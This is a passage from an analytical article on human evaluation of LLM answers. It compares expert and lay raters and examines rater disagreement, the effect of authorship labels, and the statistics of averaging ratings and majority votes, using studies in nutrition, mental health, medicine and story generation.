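- lay rater: 0.3 / √(0.64 + 0.09 + 1) = 0.3 / 1.315 ≈ 0.23
- expert rater: 0.9 / √(0.09 + 0.81 + 0.25) = 0.9 / 1.072 ≈ 0.84

The lay rater does respond to correctness, but polish and noise drown out most of the response.

With these numbers, missing knowledge lowers the lay rater's correlation more than surface cues do. Making the lay rater ignore polish, by setting *a* to zero, raises their correlation from 0.23 to just 0.29, and halving the noise instead raises it to 0.30. Giving them the expert's *b* of 0.9, with the same weakness for polish and the same noise, raises it to 0.57.

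The model also shows that favouring polished answers does no harm when polish and correctness tend to go together. If the two had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because careful writers also check their facts, the original lay rater's correlation with correctness would be 0.50. Relying on polish can therefore work well with human authors but fail with an LLM that writes equally well whether or not it is right.

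### Different ideas of a good answer

A heavy weight on polish may also be a preference, since experts and lay people may want different things from an answer.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay people to write down what a good answer should contain. The experts were five registered dietitians and five licensed maths teachers. The lay participants were five people who had received professional advice on their diet and five who had been helped by a tutor or teaching assistant.

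Each participant worked through three requests in their field. The nutrition requests were about breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease (a chronic gut condition) and weight loss. The maths requests asked for a hint, feedback on a student's error and an explanation of a concept. Participants read each request and wrote criteria for judging an answer before seeing any answers. They then read answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and revised their criteria or added new ones.

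Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts favour facts and long-term value, while lay people favour usability and more immediate needs. For example, one dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar. Another wanted answers about weight loss to leave out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. Teachers wanted a hint to stop after the first step so the student would do the rest. Lay people asked for bullet points, plain language, affordable food and examples.

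The counts complicate this conclusion. The table shows the average number of criteria per person in each theme, before and after people saw the answers. Each figure is the sum of the published averages within that theme. "Guidance" includes practical advice, personalisation and questions to the user.

| Field and theme | Experts, before | Experts, after | Lay people, before | Lay people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
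| Nutrition: accuracy | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Nutrition: guidance | 12.4 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Nutrition: clarity | 0 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Nutrition: format | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Nutrition: tone | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Maths: accuracy | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Maths: guidance | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Maths: clarity | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Maths: format | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
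| Maths: tone | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Before seeing any answers, lay people wrote nearly as many criteria about the accuracy of nutrition advice as dietitians did, but theirs were less exact. For example, the dietitian set a limit for sugar, while a lay person asked for every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A full list of figures would satisfy that person even if some were wrong. The difference seems to come more from missing knowledge than from different values.

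Dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria requiring the answer to ask the user follow-up questions, while lay people wrote none until they had seen the answers. Lay people never wrote a criterion about the safety of a diet, before or after reading the answers. They presumably wanted a safe diet, but may not have thought of safety as something that could go wrong.

Both lay people and dietitians cared about clarity. The dietitians wrote no criteria about it before reading the answers, but added five each afterwards, twice as many as the lay people did. They may have taken clarity for granted until they read answers that lacked it. One dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", while an LLM wrote a criterion for the same request that answers should explain it.

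Both groups also took criteria from the answers they were judging. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should give this verdict right away. Lay people noticed some gaps too, and asked for a calorie threshold and the number of calories needed to maintain a person's weight. Reading three answers side by side may have helped them, since they could see in one answer what another had left out.

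With only five people in each group, one talkative participant could change these averages a good deal. The interviewers also asked what information an answer should include, which may have encouraged lay people to think about facts. Most importantly, Szymanski and colleagues had no one score answers using these criteria. The study shows that the groups ask for somewhat different things, but not how much these differences affect their ratings.

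The wording of a rating task can also change which criteria people use. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers' overall scores followed the errors more closely when they had just checked for a list of specific errors than when they gave only an overall score. Some of this may reflect a wish to be consistent, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores. Telling people to look for errors also doesn't teach them how to recognise one, and even with the list, the crowdworkers found few of the factual errors.

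### Comparison with other answers

Raters' judgement of an answer also depends on the other answers they see with it. In *Are Experts Needed?*, Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2023) studied reflections, in which a therapist briefly restates what a client has said. Nine lay people and nine specialists in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, judged whether reflections made sense and fitted the conversation, without knowing who or what had written each one.

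The raters first judged 15 reflections by real therapists mixed with others by GPT-2, an early and fairly weak language model. At least three days later, they judged the same 15 reflections mixed with others by the much stronger GPT-3. Three lay people and three experts rated each reflection at each stage. The table shows how often they called the reflections coherent.

| Reflections | Lay raters | Experts |
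|---|---|---|
| Therapists', mixed with GPT-2's | 84% | 82% |
| Therapists', mixed with GPT-3's | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-2's | 41% | 38% |
| GPT-3's | 65% | 82% |

Lay people approved of the therapists' replies much less often when they were shown beside GPT-3's, even though the wording was the same. In one case, a client was angry that a parent had found a hidden stash, and the therapist replied that it was "your stuff". One lay rater accepted this reply at first but later dismissed it as parroting the client.

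Wu and colleagues conclude that lay people are more easily influenced by the surrounding texts than experts are, because the drop was statistically significant only for lay people. That is not enough to show that the two groups differ. The drop was 24 percentage points for lay people and 9 for experts, and a rough calculation gives the difference a standard error of about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The GPT-3 stage also always came second, so practice may have made both groups stricter.

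Raters may judge an answer partly by contrast with the others they see, so a mediocre answer could earn four stars among poor answers and two among excellent ones. This is a bigger problem when a study compares average scores from different sets of answers. If experts and lay people rate the same set, contrast may change how strict both groups are without changing how well they tell good answers from bad.

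### Effort

Crowdworkers are paid for finishing tasks, and checking facts is slow, so they have a reason to skip it. The study by Hosking and colleagues is unusually good evidence that this matters. It compared crowdworkers with researchers who specialised in language technology and had no special training in most of the subjects covered by the product descriptions and how-to guides they read. The researchers still found factual errors in about five times as many ordinary texts as the crowdworkers did, so a large gap can arise without any difference in professional knowledge of the subject.

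Crowdworkers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few could have had time to look up many. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both texts and check each for seven kinds of error.

The crowdworkers rated the irrelevant text lower than the other text in the pair over 97% of the time, so they weren't clicking at random. But passing this test doesn't show that they checked the facts, because noticing that a text is about the wrong subject takes far less work than checking whether its claims are true.

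Part of the difference also comes from how the researchers combined the ratings. They generally took the majority verdict of four crowdworkers, so an error that only one of them noticed did not appear in the results. The crowdworkers may have noticed more errors than the table shows.

Low effort may also explain some of the crowdworkers' poor agreement with experts on empathy. Wu and colleagues instead chose lay raters they knew personally and monitored their work. These raters agreed with one another about GPT-2's reflections almost as much as the experts did (kappa 0.42 against 0.44). They may have done well because they took more care, or because judging whether a reply makes sense needs little training.

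More time doesn't always produce better judgements. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* found almost no correlation between accuracy and the time people spent (0.099). But people may spend longer on difficult claims and still get them wrong, which could hide a benefit from working carefully. None of these studies varied pay or time limits while keeping everything else the same, which would be a better test.

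### Do better answers widen the gap?

As AI systems improve, their most obvious errors should become rarer, and those that remain may be ones that only a specialist would recognise. For this reason, Reiter (2023) argues in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* that lay evaluation becomes less useful as language models get better. He recalls a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which lay people and experts gave similar results, and suspects that such agreement would be less likely with modern systems.

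The illustrative model shows that the argument needs two parts. If answers become more alike in quality, both experts and lay raters find it harder to tell them apart. Halving the standard deviation of correctness lowers the expert's correlation from 0.84 to 0.61 and the lay rater's from 0.23 to 0.12, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.61 to 0.49.

The gap grows if answers vary as much as before but the remaining errors are harder for lay people in particular to notice. If the lay rater's *b* falls from 0.3 to 0.1 while the expert's stays at 0.9, the lay correlation falls to 0.08 and the gap rises to 0.76. If answers also vary less, the gap is 0.57, slightly smaller than at the start. Better answers can therefore make lay ratings nearly useless without widening the gap, because the experts' ratings get worse too.

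The counselling study is the closest thing to a measurement. Lay people's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.74 for GPT-2's reflections and 0.44 for GPT-3's. Reiter takes this drop as evidence that problems in better texts are harder for lay people to find.

But the experts' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, also fell, from 0.44 to 0.04. Kappa is unstable when one category is rare, which may explain some of the fall, since another version of the measure stayed at about 0.4. Even so, the experts called 82% of the answers coherent, which left little variation for lay scores to match, so the correlation could have fallen even if lay people had become no worse at judging coherence. The study's only reference judgement was the experts' own scores, so it could not directly measure how well either group told good reflections from bad.

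On average, the lay raters found more fault with GPT-3's reflections than the experts did, calling 35% of them incoherent compared with the experts' 18%. Much of the difference came from parroting, which lay people marked 19% of the time and experts 7%. A therapist's reflection is supposed to restate what the client said, so the experts probably saw good practice in some of what lay people took for pointless repetition.

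## How far can experts serve as the standard?

In the counselling study, the experts accepted many reflections that lay people dismissed as parroting. The lay people were the worse judges only if the experts were right. Most research on the gap between experts and lay people assumes the experts are right, often relying on a handful of them. But experts may disagree with one another, know little about the specific question or have blind spots.

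### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

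The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight criteria. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.27 across all the ratings. Researchers often call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC to 0.53, which counts as only fair agreement.

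But the psychiatrists' scores were closer together than these figures suggest. The average distance between a psychiatrist's score and the mean of all three was between 0.46 and 0.60 points, depending on the type of risk. If two raters give an answer 4 and the third gives it 3, the average distance is 0.44. An ICC compares raters' disagreements with the differences between the answers, so even small disagreements could have produced a low ICC if most of the answers were of similar quality.

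Kappa can mislead in the same way, because it is unstable when one category is rare. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians checked how LLMs had categorised health questions and gave nearly everything top marks. Their scores were identical 83% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.00 to 0.18.

The psychiatrists also differed in strictness, most of all on boundaries, where one averaged 3.8 and another gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. Differences in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one rater gave every answer a 4, another a 3 and a third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no two raters ranked any answers in opposite orders. So a negative alpha doesn't necessarily mean, as Jafari and colleagues infer, that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low.

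The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but only by 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). They disagreed just as much about answers that might reinforce hallucinations. But Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

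Interviews afterwards suggested that the psychiatrists had different priorities. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third about whether the answer would suit people from different cultures. One of them said that there is no objective test for a good response.

### Where experts agree better

Experts can reach fairly high agreement, even in mental health. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a safety test for chatbots in which trained clinicians rated the same simulated conversations and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The test's designers had narrowed its questions and put them in a structured sequence. The figure isn't directly comparable with those in the psychiatrists' study, because the conversations and the statistic differ, but clearer questions probably improve agreement.

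Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would solve the problem, because experts who discuss their ratings for long enough may simply conform. A narrow list of questions has a similar drawback, since clinicians can agree on every item and still think the list leaves out something important.

Experts seem to agree more when the question is factual. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five LLMs had answered clinical questions correctly, and their average kappa was 0.61.

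Some disagreement among experts comes from the questions they are given. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree about a chatbot's answer, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

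An unreliable panel doesn't necessarily exaggerate the expert–lay gap. If the panel's errors are random, they lower everyone's correlation with its scores. For a panel whose average score has reliability *r*,

correlation with the panel ≈ correlation with true quality × √*r*

The psychiatrists' averaged scores had a reliability of about 0.525, so using them as the standard would multiply each rater's correlation with correctness by √0.525, or about 0.72. In the earlier model of a rating, the expert's correlation would fall from 0.84 to about 0.61 and the lay rater's from 0.23 to about 0.17. The gap between them would shrink from 0.61 to 0.44.

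Preferences that experts share can make them look like better judges of quality than they are. Suppose every doctor on a panel likes terse answers, and so does the doctor whose ratings researchers compare with the panel's. That doctor will agree with the panel partly for reasons unrelated to quality, and a lay rater without the same preference will look worse by comparison.

### Who counts as an expert?

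Panels of three or four experts are common. *MedBot vs RealDoc*, a study of answers about rare diseases, invited seven physicians and used the ratings of the four who finished. With so few people, one unusually strict expert can change the result. The experts may also be the paper's own authors, as in the Hannover study.

Some panels are much larger. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical LLMs, a group of 90 physicians and a group of 45 had the same 82,500 decisions to make about whether an answer met a criterion. The groups agreed well overall, but agreement was low in more than 28% of cases for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 5% to 7% for the three models on which they agreed best. A panel that judges one chatbot reliably may therefore be less reliable with another. Of the 90 physicians in the larger group, 80 were residents, who are still in training.

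Sometimes "expert" means little more than someone with experience of giving advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), raters including teachers, human resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors compared LLMs' advice on self-discipline with popular replies from Reddit. The researchers call these raters experts "although they may not technically be".

These raters preferred the LLMs' advice and thought it more likely to work. A fitness coach may know a lot about helping people keep to a routine, but it is less clear that a human resources officer knows more about this than other people do. The study did not follow anyone who took the advice, so its finding about effectiveness is the raters' prediction.

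### Errors that experts don't look for

Even well-qualified experts can miss errors that are easy to check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers to assess an LLM's answers about papers they had written themselves. All ten noticed, without prompting, that the LLM had misinterpreted their work. They also checked numbers, equations and technical terms closely. The LLM often invented parts of citations, but only one expert set out to check them. Another happened to notice a citation error because the LLM had got the scientist's own name wrong.

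The scientists then used a list of 34 questions about possible errors. With it, eight found invented citation details, according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, since the scientists always used the list after the free reading. They also found the list tiring.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know LLMs invent references, or were put off by the work of checking them in limited time. The system used Mixtral, a fairly small open model, and newer systems may make fewer such errors. Checking whether a reference exists mainly requires access to a library catalogue, not scientific training. A lay person with the same list might have found as many invented references as the scientists, but would probably have missed most of the scientific mistakes.

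### What a label does to the ratings

Ratings also depend on who people think wrote an answer. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, three clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to patients on Reddit as more empathetic than physicians' replies. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, repeated the comparison with 1,454 lay raters and 65 of the original questions. Each person rated one reply from 1 to 5, after seeing a sometimes false label saying who wrote it.

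| Rating | Actual author | Labelled as a chatbot's | Labelled as a physician's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Empathy | Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Quality of information | Chatbot | 3.94 | 4.19 |
| Quality of information | Physician | 3.10 | 3.22 |
| Trust | Chatbot | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Trust | Physician | 2.76 | 3.12 |

The physician label raised every rating by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The actual author made a larger difference, with the chatbot's replies rated 0.8 to 1.1 points higher. People therefore preferred the chatbot's replies whatever the label, and liked them most when they thought a physician had written them. Ruben and colleagues did not check whether the replies were accurate.

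The researchers recruited 2,484 people but kept only those who passed several checks, including whether they remembered the label. Of those, 978 had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the researchers assigned the two labels equally often, they excluded far more people from the chatbot groups. Those who remained in the chatbot groups may then have differed from the others, which could account for some of the label's effect.

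Other experiments have mostly found similar effects. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label made medical advice seem less empathetic and less reliable, but no harder to understand. But Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that labels made no difference to the average ratings of very short stories.

Experts' ratings may also depend on who they think wrote an answer. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists to rate unlabelled replies to letters from a Swedish newspaper's advice column. Experts had written half the replies and GPT-4 the other half. The clinicians guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time, but they gave much higher scores to replies they believed an expert had written. These averaged 3.75 for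 scientific quality, compared with 2.93 for replies they attributed to AI, and 4.12 for emotional empathy, compared with 2.42.

Franke Föyen and colleagues see this as bias in favour of experts. But the clinicians judged for themselves who had written each reply, and may have concluded that the good ones came from experts. This probably explains much of the difference, since the gap in emotional empathy was 1.7 points, about five times as large as the effect of the labels that Ruben and colleagues assigned. Randomly labelling replies for clinicians would show how much the stated source matters to them.

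Experienced doctors may also misjudge AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, sometimes abandoned a correct decision even though the AI was also correct. Experienced doctors did this more often than others. Distrust of AI is one possible reason, but experienced doctors were also more confident whether or not the AI was right.

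Responding to a label can be rational. A patient who can't check an answer has some reason to trust it more if an accountable physician wrote it, but a rater who can check the facts needs this clue less, because changing the label doesn't change the facts.

### What lay people are better placed to judge

The parent in the fever example needs an answer they can understand and use, and a doctor may be a poor judge of whether they can do either. A doctor who reads "watch for dehydration" thinks of a dry mouth or fewer wet nappies. The instruction seems clear to the doctor, who supplies these details without noticing, but the parent may not know what to look for.

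Ruben and colleagues describe a study of rheumatology answers by Ye and colleagues (2024) that fits this explanation. Four rheumatologists rated a chatbot's answers as less readable than physicians' answers, while 17 patients rated the two about equally readable. The specialists may have misjudged what patients find readable, but the samples were small. The physicians who marked the German clinical questions also agreed poorly on how difficult the questions were (alpha of 0.21). This is only indirect evidence, since judging how hard a question is differs from judging how hard an answer is to follow.

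However, people can believe they have understood something when they haven't. A parent's rating of clarity is useful, but it is safer to ask what they would do if a ten-week-old baby had a temperature of 38.5°C. The parent's reply shows whether they understood the answer, and a doctor can judge whether the answer is right.

Lay people have more authority than experts on whether they felt heard. According to earlier research that Ruben and colleagues cite, lay people tend to define empathy in terms of the whole relationship, while physicians put relatively more weight on their own emotional experience. In the study of support conversations described earlier, crowdworkers' ratings came closer than experts' to what recipients said they had felt.

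In another study that Ruben and colleagues cite, people felt more heard by a chatbot's reply than by a person's until they learned that a chatbot had written it. People may be making a mistake if they rate a reply as less accurate because it is labelled as a chatbot's, but if they feel less heard on learning that nobody was listening, their lower rating honestly reports how they feel.

Some researchers already divide the judging between experts and lay people. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care, people from outside healthcare rated only the empathy of each explanation, while healthcare professionals rated empathy and one other quality.

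Whether people can act on advice depends partly on circumstances only they know, as it did for the survivors of abuse. A parent knows whether they can get to a hospital tonight, but not whether it is safe to wait until morning.

### Is the gap only a difference of taste?

Experts have different tastes. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, some scientists wanted full technical detail, while others called the same level of detail wordy. Some admired the LLM's expressions of uncertainty, and others found them frustrating. If experts and lay people differ only in such preferences, neither group is missing anything.

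This objection fails when a fact settles the matter. In one case, the LLM referred to page 13 of an article that had ten pages. Someone who found the answer convincing had missed an error, not expressed a different preference. The article's length shows that the reference was wrong, and it would still be wrong if a whole panel of experts had overlooked it.

The objection is much stronger when people dispute the criterion. The strictest psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave high marks for boundaries only if an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A more lenient colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether an answer should include the reminder, even though anyone can check whether it is there.

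Research could settle part of this dispute by testing whether such reminders lead people to seek professional help or just to stop using the chatbot. That would still leave the question of how to weigh the danger of relying too much on a chatbot against the harm of driving away someone who has no other support, and patients and carers have a stake in that decision too. A user who rates an answer without the reminder highly may have noticed the omission and, like the more lenient psychiatrist, thought the reminder unnecessary.

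## Does averaging many lay ratings close the gap?

The average of three psychiatrists' scores for AI answers was about twice as reliable as one psychiatrist's scores. Lay ratings cost far less than a psychiatrist's, so researchers can average dozens of them for each answer. Whether averaging makes up for lay raters' lack of training depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

Averaging many ratings reduces independent errors, which differ from one rater to the next, but not errors that raters share. Suppose 100 parents rate the fever reply that leaves out the warning about young babies. One misreads a sentence, another is in a bad mood, and a third gives everything five stars. Some of these errors raise the average and others lower it, so they largely cancel out. But if most of the parents have never heard of the danger, most will score the reply too high, and the average will be too high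 as well.

### A limit that more raters cannot raise

The earlier model treats a rating as a mixture of polish, correctness and noise. Suppose that *n* lay raters all give polish the same weight *a* and correctness the same weight *b*, and that only their noise differs. Their average rating is then

average rating = *a* × surface polish + *b* × correctness + average noise

Adding up *n* independent noise terms gives a variance of *n*σ². Dividing the total by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves σ² / *n*. The terms for polish and correctness do not shrink, because every rater contributes the same amount. So

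correlation with correctness = *b* / √(*a*² + *b*² + σ² / *n*)

The table uses the same numbers as before. The middle column shows lay raters who ignore polish but are otherwise the same.

| Raters averaged | Lay raters | Lay raters who ignore polish | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

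Averaging the ratings of ten ordinary lay raters works somewhat better than using one rater, but no number of them gets past 0.35. If they ignored polish, the average of 27 would match a single expert, even though each responds only weakly to correctness. Averaging can therefore make up for weak judgement, but not for a shared preference for something other than correctness, such as polish.

Real raters differ in how much they like polish. If some love it and others distrust it, averaging partly cancels these differences too, leaving only the group's average preference. The experts in the model also slightly favour polish, which is why their average stops at 0.95.

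### How many raters make an average reliable?

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula in 1910 that predicts how reliable an average will be. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, such as an ICC, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula follows from the same reduction in noise, because averaging ratings from *k* people keeps the variation that comes from differences between the answers and divides the rest by *k*. For the three psychiatrists, whose individual ICC was 0.27, the formula gives 3 × 0.27 / (1 + 2 × 0.27) = 0.53, which matches their study's result.

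Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a chosen reliability:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

In the study of emotional support by Chi and colleagues, the reliability of a single lay rater's scores (ICC) was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsing the user's view. To reach 0.8, which many researchers would consider good, it would take the average of about 10 raters for soothing and 46 for endorsement. The study had about three raters per reply, which implies a reliability of 0.55 for soothing and 0.21 for endorsement.

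The figure of 46 raters is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the endorsement ICC runs from −0.01 to 0.19. At the top of that range, about 17 raters would be enough. If the true ICC were zero, no number of raters would be enough, because their ratings would have nothing in common. The interval for soothing, from 0.15 to 0.44, implies between 5 and 23 raters.

An average of many ratings can be reliable but wrong, because raters who make the same mistake also agree. In the model, the average of ten lay ratings has a reliability of 0.88 but a correlation with correctness of 0.33, because the raters agree mostly about how polished an answer is.

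For endorsement, though, more lay raters would probably help. The lay average agreed with the experts' average at a kappa of 0.41, even though it was very noisy. An average's correlation with an outside standard should rise with the square root of its reliability. Even at the top of the ICC's range, where averaging helps least, going from 3 raters to 17 would raise 0.41 to about 0.57. This is a rough estimate because it treats kappa as a correlation, but it suggests that a good part of the lay raters' error was independent.

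### Four crowdworkers for one expert

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) makes the best-known case for replacing experts with several lay people. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to do five language tasks already done by experts or in earlier studies. Ten workers judged each item, and the researchers took the average or the majority vote.

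| Task | Items | Result for ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for one expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | Correlation of 0.952 with an earlier study | 0.958 in a previous repeat |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91% to 96% |
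| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | 94% correct | None for the same task |
| Choose the meaning of "president" | 177 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |

On the headlines, a single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts'. Averaging four workers' ratings raised this to 0.61, slightly above a typical expert's correlation of 0.60 with the other experts. The number of workers needed to match an expert ranged from two for anger, disgust and sadness to nine for surprise. For fear, ten workers reached only 0.69, compared with 0.71 for one expert.

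The 21,690 judgements cost about $26 in total. The comparison slightly favours the workers because it compares a group of them with one expert, and averaging would improve the experts' ratings too.

The majority of workers differed from the experts' reference labels on only one item, and the workers were right. In a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, the reference label for "president" was the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed.

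Snow and colleagues also used the headline ratings to train a simple program to recognise emotions. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one worker's rating per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggest this happened because different workers rated different headlines, so their personal biases partly cancelled out, whereas one expert's bias affected every headline.

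These tasks suited averaging. Workers only had to choose from a few options or give a number within a fixed range, and the texts were short enough to read in full. More importantly, any fluent reader of English already knows what "president" can mean and whether "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". Workers could be careless or interpret a scale differently, but they had little reason to make the same mistake. For the headlines, the standard was itself an average of people's impressions of emotion, and other readers are likely to share those impressions.

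None of Snow and colleagues' tasks tested whether a crowd can notice that a text omits something no one in the crowd has heard of.

### Six hundred ratings of stories

Averaging worked much less well on longer texts. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) studied 200 short stories written by people and 200 written by GPT-2. Three crowdworkers and three English teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to its prompt. The researchers expected the human stories to score higher on everything except perhaps likability, but they had no separate check on each story's quality.

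The table shows two of the four ratings. Crowdworkers rated the human stories on three different days, so the first row gives a range.

| Raters and format | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, rated separately | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
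| Teachers, rated separately | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

When crowdworkers rated human and AI stories separately, they scored the human stories 0.02 to 0.27 points higher for relevance, depending on the day. Teachers scored them 1.28 points higher. Each crowd average came from about 600 ratings, so if the ratings had been independent, chance would typically have moved it by only about 0.05 points. Yet the crowd's average relevance score for the same human stories fell by 0.25 points from one day to another.

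The ratings were not independent, because a few workers rated more than half of the stories. If one of them is unusually generous, it affects hundreds of ratings. So 600 ratings can contain far less information than one rating from each of 600 people.

On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. Removing these ratings from one day's results raised the human stories' coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33. Hurried ratings can therefore bias an average as well as add noise.

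Showing the human and GPT-2 stories side by side widened the gap between their relevance ratings to 0.79 points without adding any raters. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous. If all raters do this, they share the same error, and collecting more ratings in the same format would make the average more precise without removing that error.

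The format also explains some of the teachers' advantage. The same three teachers rated both sets, a week apart, so they could apply the same standards to both. When crowdworkers rated the sets separately, each set had different raters, and most rated only one or two stories. The teachers said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard.

Using crowdworkers also saved little money. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowdworkers and $187.50 with the teachers, although doctors or lawyers would presumably charge more than teachers.

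*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that crowdworkers tend to judge a text more by its form than its content. Averaging their ratings doesn't remove this bias, because the raters tend to share it. The survey also cites advice to use experts to judge whether a text is useful or repeats itself, and crowdworkers to judge other qualities.

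More recent evidence on averaging is limited. In the 2025 study of support conversations, Kumar and colleagues found that averaging crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap with experts, but the conversations they cite for this had a median of only three crowdworkers each. If a single crowdworker's ratings had a reliability of 0.1, the average of three would have a reliability of 0.25 and the average of thirty would have a reliability of 0.77. The result therefore shows that three crowdworkers are too few, but leaves open whether thirty would be enough. However, a larger crowd would still score replies more generously than the experts did.

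### When more voters make the result worse

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater. Suppose people vote on whether a reply is safe, and each has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Number of voters | Each voter is right 60% of the time | Each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
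| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With three voters, the majority is right if at least two of them are. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority has about a 35% chance (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6). As the number of voters grows, the majority settles on whichever answer each person is more likely to give. If only 40% of parents know the warning about young babies, a large group of them will almost always vote that the incomplete reply is safe.

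The majority's accuracy therefore depends on how likely people are to be right about each particular answer, which an overall accuracy figure can hide. Suppose that six of ten replies have faults that each lay person recognises 80% of the time, and the other four have omissions that each recognises 30% of the time. A single lay person is right about 60% of the replies on average. A majority of 101 such people would catch nearly all of the six obvious faults and almost none of the four omissions, so it would still be right about only 60% of the replies, rather than the 98% that the first table column might suggest.

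Giving better raters more weight does not solve this. Snow and colleagues weighted each worker's votes by the worker's accuracy on items that experts had already labelled. Workers who guessed at random got no weight, and those who were usually wrong got negative weight, so their "yes" counted as evidence for "no". The weighting raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on whether one sentence follows from another and by 3.4 points on the order of events. But in the ten-reply example, every lay person is 60% accurate overall, so they would all get the same positive weight, even on the omissions that most of them miss.

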